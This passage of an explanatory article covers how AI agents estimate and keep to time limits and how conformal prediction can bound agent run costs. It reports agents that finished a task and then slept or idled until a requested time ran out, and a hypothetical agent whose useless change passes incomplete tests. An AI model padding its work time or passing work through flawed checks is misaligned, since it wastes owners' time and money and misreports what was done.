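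This account fits the finding that agents underestimated input tokens the most, but none of these studies tested it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko say their experiments can't distinguish between explanations of where agents' time estimates come from. The two teams also used different models and tasks, which could explain part of the contrast, and neither team asked the same agent to forecast both tokens and time for the same run.

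### Knowing how much time has passed

An agent with a time limit needs to know how much time has passed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took 23 finished tasks and asked each agent how long its run had lasted. The answers were almost exact when the agents had a tool that reported elapsed time. Without the tool they were still good, and Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. Many agents searched the records of their runs, which are full of clues such as file dates and test reports that end with the number of seconds the tests took.

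When the researchers removed these clues, Sol's typical miss rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Much of this came from short exam questions. On the remaining tasks, typical misses were factors of 1.4 to 2.0. Garikaparthi gave the models no time cues, and GPT-4o afterwards estimated "30 seconds" for runs that had lasted ten minutes.

An agent reports how long it has worked mostly by reading timestamps that other software wrote, so the owner can read the harness's timer instead. *Coding agents sense of time* recommends that the harness add the elapsed time to every turn. It also cites an experiment in which models kept to deadlines stated in turns of conversation but not to the same deadlines stated in minutes.

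### Working for a requested time

The largest part of AgentTime tests what it calls "duration-following". Each task included an instruction to work on it "for a full" period, such as 20 minutes, and to do as well as possible in that time. Each agent tried every task with three requested times, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. The requested times ranged from about a minute to 60 hours, but only four tasks had any over 8.3 hours. Nothing stopped a run at the requested time.

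Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 39% for Sol and 4% for Fable. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Fable worked 1.9 times longer on the same task, compared with 5.0 times for Sol and 12.1 times for Astra. Fable ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It followed the requested time more closely on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve.

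An agent can also start counting too late. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. It then tried to finish within 75 seconds of that check, and answered after 15 minutes.

To test whether the harness was responsible, the researchers swapped harnesses on 34 of the tasks, running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code. Fable's on-time rate fell from 5% to 1%, so its own harness was not the problem. Astra's fell from 61% to 27%. Part of Astra's drop may come from the different provider used for the swapped runs. Each of its steps there took a median of 25 seconds, which leaves little room for adjustment in a 75-second request. An on-time rate measured with one harness and provider may not hold with another.

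### Sleeping until the time is up

An agent that ends on time may have stopped working earlier. Among 158 Astra runs with transcripts clear enough to classify, 14 appeared to finish the task and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Another 74 spent the end of the run rechecking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. Fable once had its answer to an exam question about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then checked the clock repeatedly until the time had passed.

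The instruction had asked agents to work for the full period, so an agent that slept was following it literally. The extra time usually didn't improve the score, which stayed the same between the shortest and longest requests on nearly two thirds of tasks and rose on about a quarter. Exceptions included a computer-use task on which Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

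If the owner tells her agent to spend two hours on the discount bug, she may wait two hours for a five-minute fix. Rewarding the agent for finishing at exactly the stated time would encourage the same delay. She would do better to ask for the fix as soon as it is ready, with two hours as the limit.

### A requested time is not a maximum

AgentTime did not test telling agents to finish within a maximum time, but its results give some idea of how well a requested time limits a run. Astra ran more than 5% over the requested time in 34% of its runs, Fable in 41% and Sol in 48%. The three agents are much closer together here than on punctuality, because Fable often finished early, which is unpunctual but would not break a maximum. Astra's overruns were small, with a median of 15%, and most came on the shortest requests, where 15% can be only seconds. An agent told to finish within a time might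 overrun less often than one told to take that long.

Keeping to a requested time is a different skill from promising the maximum time a job will take, because only the promise requires the agent to know beforehand how much work there is. Astra missed requested times by a typical factor of 1.18 and its own forecasts by a factor of 2.9.

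## How can past runs give a bound with a known failure rate?

The shop's owner can't know beforehand how often runs will use more tokens or minutes than agents forecast. A record of past runs can give her an upper bound with a known failure rate, even though nobody can list the steps of the next task. Conformal prediction calculates this bound from the tokens or minutes that past runs used, or from past errors in forecasting them, without assuming that these numbers follow any particular distribution.

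### The rank rule

The owner picks α, the share of tasks on which the bound may fail. She then computes *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where *n* is the number of past runs and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The bound for the next task is the *k*-th smallest cost among those runs.

Suppose the agent works on nine more bugs after the ten in the earlier example, and the 19 costs are $2, $2, $2, $3, $3, $3, $3, $4, $4, $4, $5, $5, $6, $6, $7, $8, $9, $14 and $31. For a failure rate of 10%, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest cost, $14, is a 90% bound for the next bug.

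The proof involves counting the ranks that the next bug's unknown cost could take when sorted with the 19 past costs. If the next bug could equally well have come at any place among the past ones, its cost is equally likely to have each of the twenty ranks. It exceeds the 18th smallest past cost only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a chance of 2/20, or 10%. In general, the new cost stays within the bound if it ranks *k*-th or lower among all *n* + 1 costs, which has a chance of *k*/(*n* + 1), at least 1 − α. Ties don't weaken the guarantee, because a cost equal to the bound doesn't exceed it. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) proves that without ties, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), so with a long record the rule is barely more cautious than it has to be.

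The proof assumes what statisticians call exchangeability, which is weaker than independence. If the owner draws 20 bugs from her backlog in random order, their costs are exchangeable, even though each draw changes which bugs are left. If she hands over the easy bugs first, the costs are not exchangeable, and the cost of the 20th bug will probably exceed the bound more than 10% of the time. The rule also needs past runs that ended on their own, because if a cap stopped a run at $10, the owner knows only that the full cost was more than $10.

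The "+ 1" in the formula matters when the record is short. The $10 bound covered nine of the shop's first ten bugs, but it is not a 90% bound for the eleventh. The ninth smallest of the ten costs was $9, and by the rank argument, a bound set at that cost has a guaranteed coverage of only 9/11, or 82%. A 90% bound requires *k* = 10, which gives the largest of the ten costs, $31.

### How many runs a bound needs

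With eight past runs, *k* is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, but there are only eight past costs. The new run has a one-in-nine (11%) chance of costing more than all of them, so even the most expensive past run can't serve as a 90% bound. In general, a finite bound requires at least 1/α − 1 past runs.

| Coverage wanted | Fewest runs for a finite bound | Bound from the shop's 19 runs |
|---|---|---|
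| 50% | 1 | $4 |
| 80% | 4 | $8 |
| 90% | 9 | $14 |
| 95% | 19 | $31 |
| 99% | 99 | none |

One could get a bound from fewer runs by assuming a distribution for the forecast errors. If the errors followed a normal distribution, adding 1.645 standard deviations to an unbiased forecast would give a 95% bound. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) compared this formula with the rank rule on 42,028 replies from real ChatGPT conversations. It used a straight-line formula to predict the number of tokens in each reply from the length of the conversation before it. It used about half of the data to set the margins and the rest to test them. At a target of 95%, the normal formula covered 92.0% of replies and the rank rule covered 94.85%.

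Single replies are easier to bound than agents' runs. Besanson limited the conversations to 8,000 tokens and the replies to 4,000, which removed any extreme costs. An agent's run may contain hundreds of replies, and bounding each reply does not bound their total.

### Adding a forecast

The $14 bound is seven times the cost of a $2 bug. If the agent can tell cheap bugs from expensive ones at all, its forecasts can make the bounds tighter. For each of the 19 past runs, the owner divides the actual cost by the agent's forecast from before the run. She sorts these ratios, takes the 18th smallest, and multiplies the agent's next forecast by it. The rank argument also applies to ratios, so this bound too has at least 90% coverage.

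The coverage holds even if the forecasts are far too low, but the bound can be loose if the size of the error varies from bug to bug. If an agent always forecasts half the true cost, every ratio is 2 and the corrected bound is exact. If an agent instead forecasts 16 of the 19 bugs exactly but puts the other three at a quarter of their true cost, the 18th smallest ratio is 4. The owner then has to multiply every forecast by 4, so her bound is four times the true cost for most bugs.

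The owner could instead sort the differences between actual and forecast costs. This would add the same amount to every forecast, perhaps $5, whether the forecast was $2 or $30. Ratios usually suit costs better, because errors tend to grow with the size of the job. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls the sorted quantity the "score" and considers choosing it the most important decision in applying the method. Any score gives valid coverage, but a bad one gives bounds too loose to use.

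The forecasts must come from a method that did not learn from the runs used for calibration. A predictor looks more accurate on runs it learned from than on new ones, so the ratios from those runs would be too small. If the owner trains a predictor on past runs, she has to split her record into runs for training and runs for calibration. This version of the method is called split conformal prediction. If an agent forecasts from the task alone, it needs no training runs, so she can use the whole record for calibration.

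Weak forecasts tighten a bound only slightly. Bai and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.39 between predicted and actual token counts. If the logarithms of forecasts and costs were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.39, a 90% bound that was 5 times the typical cost without forecasts would fall to about 4.4 times the typical cost for a given forecast.

### Estimating a high cost directly

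Forecasts of typical cost leave out how much the cost could vary. Two bugs might each typically cost $4 to fix, with the first almost never exceeding $6 and the second sometimes reaching $30. Multiplying both forecasts by the same number gives a bound that is too high for the first bug or too low for the second.

Quantile regression trains a predictor to estimate a high percentile of the cost. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each dollar by which the actual cost exceeds the estimate and 0.1 for each dollar by which it falls short. The average penalty is lowest when nine in ten actual costs are at or below the estimate.

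An imperfect predictor's estimated 90th percentile may not cover 90% of new tasks. Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues introduced, corrects the estimates with a separate set of runs. To get an upper bound on cost, the owner subtracts the estimated 90th percentile from the actual cost of each of 19 calibration runs, then takes the 18th smallest difference. If this is $3, she adds $3 to each new estimate, so estimates of $6 and $20 become bounds of $9 and $23. If it is −$2, the estimates were too high, and the bounds become $4 and $18.

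Romano and colleagues tested the method on 11 public datasets, including data on medical spending and bicycle rentals, aiming for ranges that contained 90% of the true values. Ranges from neural networks trained to estimate percentiles contained 88.5% of them without the correction and 90.05% with it. The corrected ranges were on average about a third narrower than those from conformal prediction with a fixed margin around a neural network's forecast.

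Ouyang and colleagues used a close relative of this method to set the token ranges of their trained predictor. They trained the predictor on two fifths of their tasks, tuned it on another fifth, and used a further fifth, about 48 tasks, to widen the ranges. With exchangeable tasks, coverage should average at least 90%, but the ranges predicted before a run started covered only 82.0% of runs. One possible reason is that they measured coverage only on tasks they had run many times, which may have differed from the tasks used to widen the ranges. About 48 tasks is also too few to set the amount of widening precisely. Ranges for the remaining tokens, predicted during a run, covered 91.2%.

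The sample size for a bound on new tasks is the number of different tasks in the record. If the owner had run the agent 19 times on a single bug, the 18th smallest cost would be a valid 90% bound for a twentieth run on that bug. It would be of little use as a bound for a new bug, because the 19 runs share whatever makes the first bug cheap or expensive to fix.

### What the 90% is an average of

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, the average over all tasks, so a bound can fail more often on some kinds of task than on others. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give an extreme example in which one group has 90% of the cases and another has 10%. If the prediction always holds in the large group and always fails in the small one, its coverage is still 90%. Conditional coverage would mean 90%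 for every kind of case, and no method can guarantee that in general. So if the discount bug looks unusually hard, the owner can't assume that $14 has a 90% chance of being enough.

She can partly solve this by calculating a separate bound for each group of tasks. Suppose 12 of the 19 bugs were display bugs, which affected how pages look, and cost $2 to $6 each. The other seven were in the checkout, and cost $5, $6, $7, $8, $9, $14 and $31. For display bugs, *k* is 13 × 0.9 = 11.7, which rounds up to 12, so the 90% bound is the largest of the 12 costs, $6, which is less than half the bound for all 19 bugs.

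The discount bug belongs to the checkout group, which has only seven runs, too few for a 90% bound. At best, the owner can quote a bound of $31 at 7/8, or 87.5%. She needs two more checkout runs to quote a 90% bound, and finer groups would each need at least nine runs. She must also define the groups using only what she knows before the run. She can't use "bugs that turned out to be hard" as a group, because she can't tell whether a new bug belongs to it.

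The guarantee also averages over the records the owner might have collected. If many shops with the same kinds of bugs each set a 90% bound from their own 19 runs, some would happen to see several expensive bugs and set a high bound, while others would see mostly cheap ones and set a low bound. The coverage of these bounds would average 90% but differ from shop to shop.

If the costs are independent draws from one continuous distribution, this coverage follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions. Angelopoulos and Bates give its parameters as *n* + 1 − *l* and *l*, where *l* is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. For 19 runs and α = 0.10, the parameters are 18 and 2, so about 42% of the shops would have a bound with less than 90% coverage, and about 8% would have one with less than 80%.

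A longer record narrows the spread in coverage. With 19 runs, nine shops in ten would have coverage between about 77% and 98%. With 99 runs the range is about 85% to 94%, and with 1,000 about 88% to 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 cases enough for most purposes.

A small shop won't have 1,000 runs, but the owner can protect herself against an unlucky record by using the cost of a higher-ranked run as her bound. If she uses the most expensive of *n* independent runs, the chance that this bound covers less than 90% of future bugs is 0.9ⁿ, or 4.7% for 29 runs. With 29 runs, she can therefore be about 95% confident that at least 90% of future bugs will cost no more than the most expensive run.

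### Tasks the agent never completes

The costs so far have covered whole runs, whether or not they fixed the bug. For a completion bound, the owner needs the cost of reaching a working fix. If the agent would never fix a bug, that cost counts as infinite, because no amount of money is enough. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses the same convention to bound the number of interactions an agent needs to succeed.

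Calibration can't produce a finite completion bound that holds for a larger share of tasks than the agent solves. If an agent solves 75% of tasks, then at most 75% end in success within any finite amount of time or money, so no finite completion bound can hold for 90% of all tasks.

Suppose five of the 19 runs, those that cost $7, $9, $14, $31 and one of the $4 runs, ended without a fix. Their completion costs are infinite, so the 18th smallest completion cost is infinite. The 14th smallest is $8, so $8 is a completion bound with 14/20, or 70%, coverage. The agent could therefore promise to fix the next bug for at most $8 with 70% coverage, and to finish or give up within $14 with 90%.

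If the owner calibrates only on the 14 successful runs, the bound applies only to bugs the agent fixes, and she doesn't know beforehand which those will be. For these runs, *k* is 15 × 0.9 = 13.5, which rounds up to 14, so the bound is again $8. This supports the promise "if I fix it, it will cost at most $8" with at least 90% coverage. For an agent that solves 75% of tasks, a bound that covers 90% of the solved tasks covers only 67.5% of all tasks.

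Many real agents would run into this limit. Ouyang and colleagues recorded success rates for 48 combinations of model, harness and test set, and none reached 90%. The highest was 88.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 on difficult exam questions. The same model had the best rate on the SWE-bench coding tasks, 54.2%. The commercial models with adjustable reasoning ran at their lowest settings, which probably reduced their success rates. The data can still support 90% bounds on the tokens a run uses before it ends, because every run either succeeded, failed or was stopped by a limit.

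*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) deals with a similar limit for answers to single questions. Its method samples several answers from a model and forms a set that should contain an acceptable one, but no set can if the model never produces an acceptable answer. Mouzouni therefore guarantees only that the set either contains an acceptable answer or is flagged to show that the answer may lie outside the samples.

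The shop's equivalent promise is "fixed within $14, or reported as unfixed by then". An agent that gave up on every bug would also keep this promise, so the owner still needs to know the agent's success rate. A second attempt raises that rate only if some of the failures were bad luck. She could also have a human programmer fix whatever the agent can't, and calibrate the bound on the combined cost of the agent and the programmer. Every bug that is eventually fixed then has a finite cost, which makes a 90% completion bound possible.

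### Several limits at once

The owner may want a bound on money and a bound on time, with a 90% chance that both hold. Under the union bound, a basic rule of probability, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. If each bound fails on at most 5% of tasks, then one or both fail on at most 10% of tasks, whether or not expensive runs also tend to be slow.

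A 95% bound needs at least 19 runs, so she would have to use the highest cost and the longest time in the shop's record as her limits. A third limit, such as one on cloud machine rent, would reduce the allowed failure rate to 3.3% for each limit and raise the minimum to 29 runs.

If the agent forecasts cost and time, she doesn't have to split the failure rate between the two bounds. For each past run, she divides the actual cost by the forecast cost and the actual time by the forecast time, and keeps the larger ratio. She then multiplies both of the agent's next forecasts by the 18th smallest of the 19 ratios she kept. The resulting bounds hold together on at least 90% of tasks. If the agent forecasts time much less accurately than cost, though, its errors on time will loosen the bound on cost too.

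### A hundred tasks at once

If the owner sets a 90% bound for each of 100 bugs, she should expect up to ten overruns. Besanson states the general rule that *K* actions, each with a failure rate of at most δ, have at most *K*δ expected overruns. The overruns don't have to be independent for this rule to hold, but one batch can have well above the average number, partly because all 100 bounds depend on the same record. If that record happened to give a bound with only 77% coverage, she should expect 23 overruns.

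For a 90% chance that none of the 100 bugs overruns, the union bound allows each bug a failure rate of 0.1%. A bound with that failure rate requires at least 999 past runs. Assuming that overruns are independent would barely help, because it would raise the allowed rate only to 0.105%.

She probably cares more about the total bill than about whether every bug stays within its bound. Adding up the 100 bounds gives a valid bound on the total, but a very loose one, because it allows for every bug costing as much as the worst of 999. If the bound is $31 per bug, the bound on the total is $3,100.

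Treating each batch of 100 bugs as one task gives a tighter bound, because cheap and expensive bugs offset each other within a batch. With nine past batches, the total for the most expensive one is a 90% bound on the next. This takes 900 runs, nearly as many as before. If costs were independent and varied as they did in the 19 runs above, a batch would cost about $640 on average, and the most expensive of nine would typically cost around $730.

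## What keeps such a bound valid when runs are cut short and tasks change?

The rank rule needs past runs that resemble the next task and that ended on their own. Both conditions tend to fail once an organization uses agents every day. What tasks cost can change with a new model, a new project, a new employee who words requests differently, or someone who drives costs up on purpose. People also stop runs that drag on, so nobody learns what those runs would have cost in full.

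Suppose the shop moves its agent to a new harness that triples every cost, roughly the gap *PLE* found between two harnesses. The owner's $14 bound came from 19 bugs and had 90% coverage. After the move, the bound covers only the kinds of bug that used to cost $4 or less, which were 10 of the 19.

Stopped runs cause a different problem, which statisticians call censoring, because they show only a minimum for the full cost. Say five runs would cost $3, $4, $6, $9 and $20 if they finished, but she loses patience and stops the $9 run at $5 and the $20 run at $8. She wants to know how many of the five exceed a $10 bound, and which bound the rank rule gives for 67% coverage.

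| How she treats the two stopped runs | Overruns of a $10 bound | Bound with 67% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| (If she knew their full costs) | 1 of 5 | $9 |
| Drops them | 0 of 3 | $6 |
| Records the amount spent as the cost | 0 of 5 | $6 |
| Counts both as overruns | 2 of 5 | none |

Dropping the stopped runs makes the bound too low, because people mostly stop the expensive ones, but counting every stopped run as an overrun makes the bound too high. The $9 run would have stayed within $10, and if two of the five costs count as unlimited, no finite amount has 67% coverage.

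Capping every run at the same amount does less damage. If the harness had stopped work on each of the shop's 19 bugs at $15, it would have cut short only the $31 run. The 18th smallest cost would still be $14, so the 90% bound would not change, but the owner could no longer calculate a 95% bound. Holmes and Marandon (2024) explain in *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis* that if observation always ends at the same point, the data contain no information about what lies beyond it, so no finite bound above that point can be valid for every possible distribution.

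### Adjusting the bound after every task

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with changing data by correcting the bound after each result. Their method keeps one adjustable setting, α*ₜ*, which is the failure rate used to calculate the bound for task *t*. It starts at the target α. After each task, the update is

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − *eₜ*),

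where *eₜ* is 1 if the task exceeded its bound and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size that the user picks. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, an overrun lowers the setting by 0.045, which makes the next bound more cautious. A task that stays within its bound raises the setting by 0.005. Nine such tasks offset one overrun, so the setting holds steady when one task in ten overruns.

Suppose the owner applies this to her 19 recorded costs. At a setting of 0.10, the bound is $14. The next bug costs $20, so the setting falls to 0.055. The rank rule now gives *k* = 20 × 0.945 = 18.9, rounded up to 19, and the bound rises to $31. It returns to $14 once nine bugs have stayed within the $31 bound. If the bug right after the $20 one had also overrun, the setting would have fallen to 0.01, and the next bound would have been unlimited because 19 runs are too few for a finite bound at that level.

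The method's guarantee depends on allowing unlimited bounds. If the setting drops below zero, the bound becomes unlimited, so the next task can't exceed it and the setting has to rise again. This keeps the setting within a narrow range. Overruns push it down and other tasks push it up, so it can stay in that range only if overruns make up close to 10% of tasks in the long run. Gibbs and Candès prove that after *T* tasks the share of overruns differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γ*T*), however the costs change. With the numbers above, this limit is 19/*T*, or 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 tasks.

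The limit on too many overruns is tighter. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) shows that the number of overruns in the first *T* tasks exceeds α*T*, rounded down, by at most α/γ + 1 − α, rounded up. For the shop's first 100 tasks, the quota is 10 and the largest possible excess is three, so at most 13 can overrun.

A smaller step makes the bounds steadier but slower to react. At γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, Liu's formula allows 21 extra overruns instead of three. Ten overruns in a row lower the setting only from 0.10 to 0.055. A shop with 20 bugs a month would need a larger step.

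Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily price swings of stocks, with a target of 90%, and measured coverage over two-year windows. With a fixed setting, coverage strayed far from 90% for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adjustment, it stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. They show four stocks, chosen because the fixed setting clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined. Besanson reports that the adaptive method also restored coverage for token forecasts on ChatGPT conversations when the data shifted.

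The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a method could reach a 10% overrun rate by quoting $1 million for nine of every ten tasks and $0 for the tenth. The average can also stay at 10% while recent tasks overrun much more often. With a small step, 100 overruns in 1,000 tasks could consist of 45 in the first 900 and 55 in the last 100. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026), which builds on adaptive conformal inference, therefore controls two averages, one since monitoring began and one over a recent window. Its guarantees hold whenever the user chooses to check.

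If the owner knows what has changed, she may not have to wait for overruns. Suppose checkout bugs become more common but each kind of bug still costs the same. She can then give past checkout runs more weight so that her record matches the new mix. Gibbs and Candès note that this reweighting needs an accurate estimate of how the mix has changed. It doesn't help when a new model changes the cost of every bug.

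### Making up for overruns nobody saw

Adaptive conformal inference requires observing whether each task exceeded its bound. If an employee stops a run at $5 and the bound was $14, nobody knows whether the completed run would have exceeded it.

Inverse-probability weighting solves this by choosing at random which runs continue. Suppose the owner lets each run continue up to its bound with probability 1/4 and stops it early otherwise. She counts each overrun she sees four times. If 12 of 100 runs would exceed their bounds, she can expect to see three of them, and 3 × 4 = 12. The count is right on average, though not in every batch. *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring* (2025) traces the technique to papers by Robins and Rotnitzky in 1992 and Robins in 1993.

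The method works only if the owner knows the probability of continuing, that probability is above zero for every run, and the draw doesn't depend on the run's hidden cost. If she instead stops the runs that look hopeless, she might see none of the 12 overruns, and her estimate, four times the number she sees, would be zero.

Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. Candès, Lei and Ren (2021), in *Conformalized Survival Analysis*, assume that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the length of observation is unrelated to survival. They pick a time, say 60 days, and keep only the patients whom the study could have followed for at least that long. They give more weight to the types of patient that the study rarely followed for so long, so that those kept resemble the original group. Coverage is approximately right if they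 estimate either the chance of long observation or the survival times well. Gui, Hore and colleagues (2022), in *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs*, let the chosen time vary with the type of patient.

These methods give lower bounds, such as "this patient will survive at least 30 days". A cautious lower bound is always available, because the observed time can't be longer than the true one. The shop's owner needs an upper bound, which is harder to get. Holmes and Marandon provide one without assuming anything about why observation ended, but only for cases that closely resemble those with known outcomes. Other cases get only a lower bound. The owner might learn that a display bug will cost between $2 and $6 and that a checkout bug will cost at least $5, which doesn't help her much in budgeting for the checkout bug.

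All of these methods also work from a fixed set of past cases. Unlike a hospital, an owner of agents can choose at random when to stop a run and can often resume it later.

However, using the weights directly in adaptive conformal inference causes large swings in the setting. With γ = 0.05, an overrun with a weight of 4 changes the setting by 0.05 × (0.1 − 4) = −0.195. If the setting was 0.10, it falls to −0.095, and the bound is unlimited for at least the next 19 tasks.

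### PROBE: choosing which runs to continue

Lotan and colleagues designed PROBE to make this combination work for agents. It bounds the number of interactions, such as tool calls, that an agent needs to complete a task successfully. In their example, a company's employees sometimes stop their agents early. The company can continue a stopped run in a sandbox, where the agent can't affect real systems, to find out whether the bound would have held. Continuing every run would be too expensive, so the company sets a budget for the average number of extra interactions per task.

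PROBE gives a bound before each task. If a run is unfinished after the employee's part, PROBE randomly decides whether to continue it up to the bound. It then uses the result to adjust later bounds.

Its first improvement is to the feedback. Plain weighting records a zero for every run that nobody continued, as if it had stayed within its bound. PROBE instead records ρ, a model's estimate of the chance that the run would have exceeded the bound. To keep the average right, it subtracts a matching amount from the runs it does continue. The corrected feedback is

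*ê* + ρ(1 − *I*/π),

where *ê* is the plain weighted result, π is the probability of continuing the run up to its bound, and *I* is 1 if PROBE continued it and 0 if not. Suppose π is 1/4, and both ρ and the true chance of an overrun are 20%.

| Outcome | Chance | Plain weighting | PROBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not continued | 75% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Continued, within the bound | 20% | 0 | −0.6 |
| Continued, exceeds the bound | 5% | 4 | 3.4 |

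Both columns average 0.2, the true chance. PROBE's column would average 0.2 even if ρ were badly wrong, because the added and subtracted amounts cancel. A good estimate reduces the variance of the feedback, though only modestly here, from 0.76 to 0.64. PROBE also changes its permitted failure rate by a percentage instead of a fixed amount, so the rate never reaches zero.

The other improvement is in how PROBE chooses π. A high probability gives more reliable feedback, while a low one uses less of the budget but gives each observed overrun a very large weight. For each task, PROBE uses its own predictions to simulate different probabilities and, among those the budget allows, picks the one with the smallest expected shortfall in coverage. Any unused budget carries over to later tasks. With a budget of 15 interactions per task and a bound of 60, PROBE can continue about one run in four.

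### What PROBE guarantees

The coverage theorem says that, with a chosen confidence, average coverage over *T* tasks is at least 1 − α minus a shortfall. Part of the shortfall comes from the feedback PROBE has recorded, and this part can be negative. The rest is an allowance for chance:

[√(2*T* ln(1/δ)/*g*) + ln(1/δ)/3] / *T*,

where *g* is the lowest probability of continuing any run to its bound, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If *g* is 1/4 and δ is 5%, the allowance is 15.6 percentage points after 1,000 tasks and 1.5 points after 100,000. With a 90% target and 1,000 tasks, the theorem would therefore promise only about 74% coverage before the recorded part of the shortfall. The case for PROBE on shorter records rests on its experiments.

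The budget theorem keeps the expected number of extra interactions per task within the budget, but an unlucky series of draws can still exceed it. In one experiment, PROBE assigned an average of 15,508 interactions to 1,000 tasks with an allowance of 15,000. Lotan and colleagues also describe a version with a hard limit, which reserves the full amount for each run and stops when too little remains for the next one. They claim no coverage for the tasks after it stops.

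### Three experiments

The most detailed results come from about 79,000 recorded runs of a coding agent on GitHub issues. The team trained a small predictor on 500 runs, then presented other runs one at a time and hid the outcomes that a limited budget would not have revealed. The table shows averages over ten repetitions of 1,000 tasks with a budget of 15 interactions per task. The first row shows the predictor without correction.

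| Method | Coverage, 90% target | Average bound | Coverage, 80% target | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | 81.7% | 80 | 69.8% | 63 |
| Adaptive method with plain weighting | 84.2% | 85 | 72.4% | 65 |
| The same, plus a penalty for each run not continued | 97.4% | 258 | 91.3% | 192 |
| PROBE | 89.5% | 113 | 79.6% | 80 |

PROBE came within about half a percentage point of both targets. At the 90% target, it assigned 14,820 interactions, about 13% of the number needed to continue every run to its bound.

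The paper mainly compares PROBE with the version in the third row, which adds a full overrun to the feedback for every run it doesn't continue. Lotan and colleagues added this penalty because the version without it had too little coverage. The software keeps the setting between 0 and 1, which cuts off the large corrections that rare, heavily weighted overruns should cause. But the penalty overcorrects, giving an average bound of 258 when the highest the predictor could give is 300. This is partly why PROBE's bounds look tight in comparison.

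The coding experiment counted the entries in each run's log, whether or not the agent fixed the issue, so its result is a predictive bound on run length and not a completion bound. The team had removed the 1.2% of runs with more than 300 entries, which are the runs an owner most needs a bound to cover.

A second experiment used medical search queries. The number of relevant documents for each query served as a proxy for the number of search steps an agent would need to find them all. PROBE's coverage was again close to 90%, and its bounds were much tighter than those of the penalised adaptive method.

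Only the third experiment counted attempts until success. One model helped another follow a set of instructions, over as many as 200 turns, until a program confirmed that the answer met them all. In this experiment, the number of interactions PROBE used stayed close to its budget of 25 per task.

### When the success check is wrong

PROBE assumes that the checker that determines whether a task is finished is reliable. Suppose the shop's tests never enter two discount codes. The agent makes a useless change, the tests pass, and the record shows a fix after six interactions. With enough such records, the bounds become too low for real fixes, even though measured coverage stays at 90%. Lotan and colleagues leave unreliable checkers to future work.

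Even with a reliable check, no finite completion bound can cover more tasks than the agent solves. If the agent solves 75%, a method set to reach 90% coverage would keep raising its bounds without reaching it.

Sometimes nobody can check whether a stated bound held, for instance because a customer keeps the run private. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a learner that must choose on each task between making a prediction and learning the true answer. Over *T* tasks, it learns the answer on a random share of *T*^(−1/3), which is 100 tasks out of 1,000, or 10,000 out of a million. Expected coverage then falls short of the target by at most an amount proportional to *T*^(−1/3), even though the learner never checks a prediction it has made. A company that sells agents could similarly run a random tenth of jobs itself, without quoting a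 bound on them.

### The price of staying within the quota at all times

An owner may want a limit on errors to hold at every point, not just on average over the long run. Liu gives the example of a factory that can correct only one wrong prediction for every ten parts it inspects. It can save unused corrections but can't borrow future ones, so the number of errors must never exceed 10% of the parts inspected so far.

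For the shop, this rule would allow no overruns in the first nine tasks, since even one would be more than 10%. The first nine bounds would therefore have to be as high as the highest possible cost. Later bounds would have to rise whenever the share of overruns neared 10%. Even if each bound had exactly a 10% chance of failing, luck alone would sometimes produce too many overruns.

Liu proves a minimum for how much this raises the owner's bounds in total, compared with those of someone who knows the distribution of costs and always quotes the best 90% bound. The owner can't avoid this excess even if she knows the distribution equally well. How fast it grows depends on when she adds it up.

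| When she adds up the excess | Growth over *T* tasks | Increase from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At an end date she knew from the start | log *T* | 2 times |
| At whichever fixed date has the highest expected excess | *T*^(1/3) | 10 times |
| At the worst moment of the actual record, in hindsight | √*T* | 32 times |

An owner who knows the end date can plan to use up her whole quota of overruns by then. If the excess has to stay low throughout, she must always keep some overruns in reserve, so she has to quote higher bounds. Judging in hindsight also picks out the moment when luck was worst. In all three cases the total excess grows more slowly than the number of tasks, so the excess per task shrinks. The results assume that costs are stable and have a known maximum.

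In an experiment on Californian house prices, Liu found that ordinary adaptive conformal inference broke the running quota in every trial, by up to 12 errors. A simple guard prevented every violation by giving the widest possible range whenever one more error would have broken the quota. It widened the ranges by an average of 2.9% with one predictor and 4.1% with another. The guard could widen ranges for an agent's costs much more, because the most expensive conceivable run may cost hundreds of times as much as a typical one.

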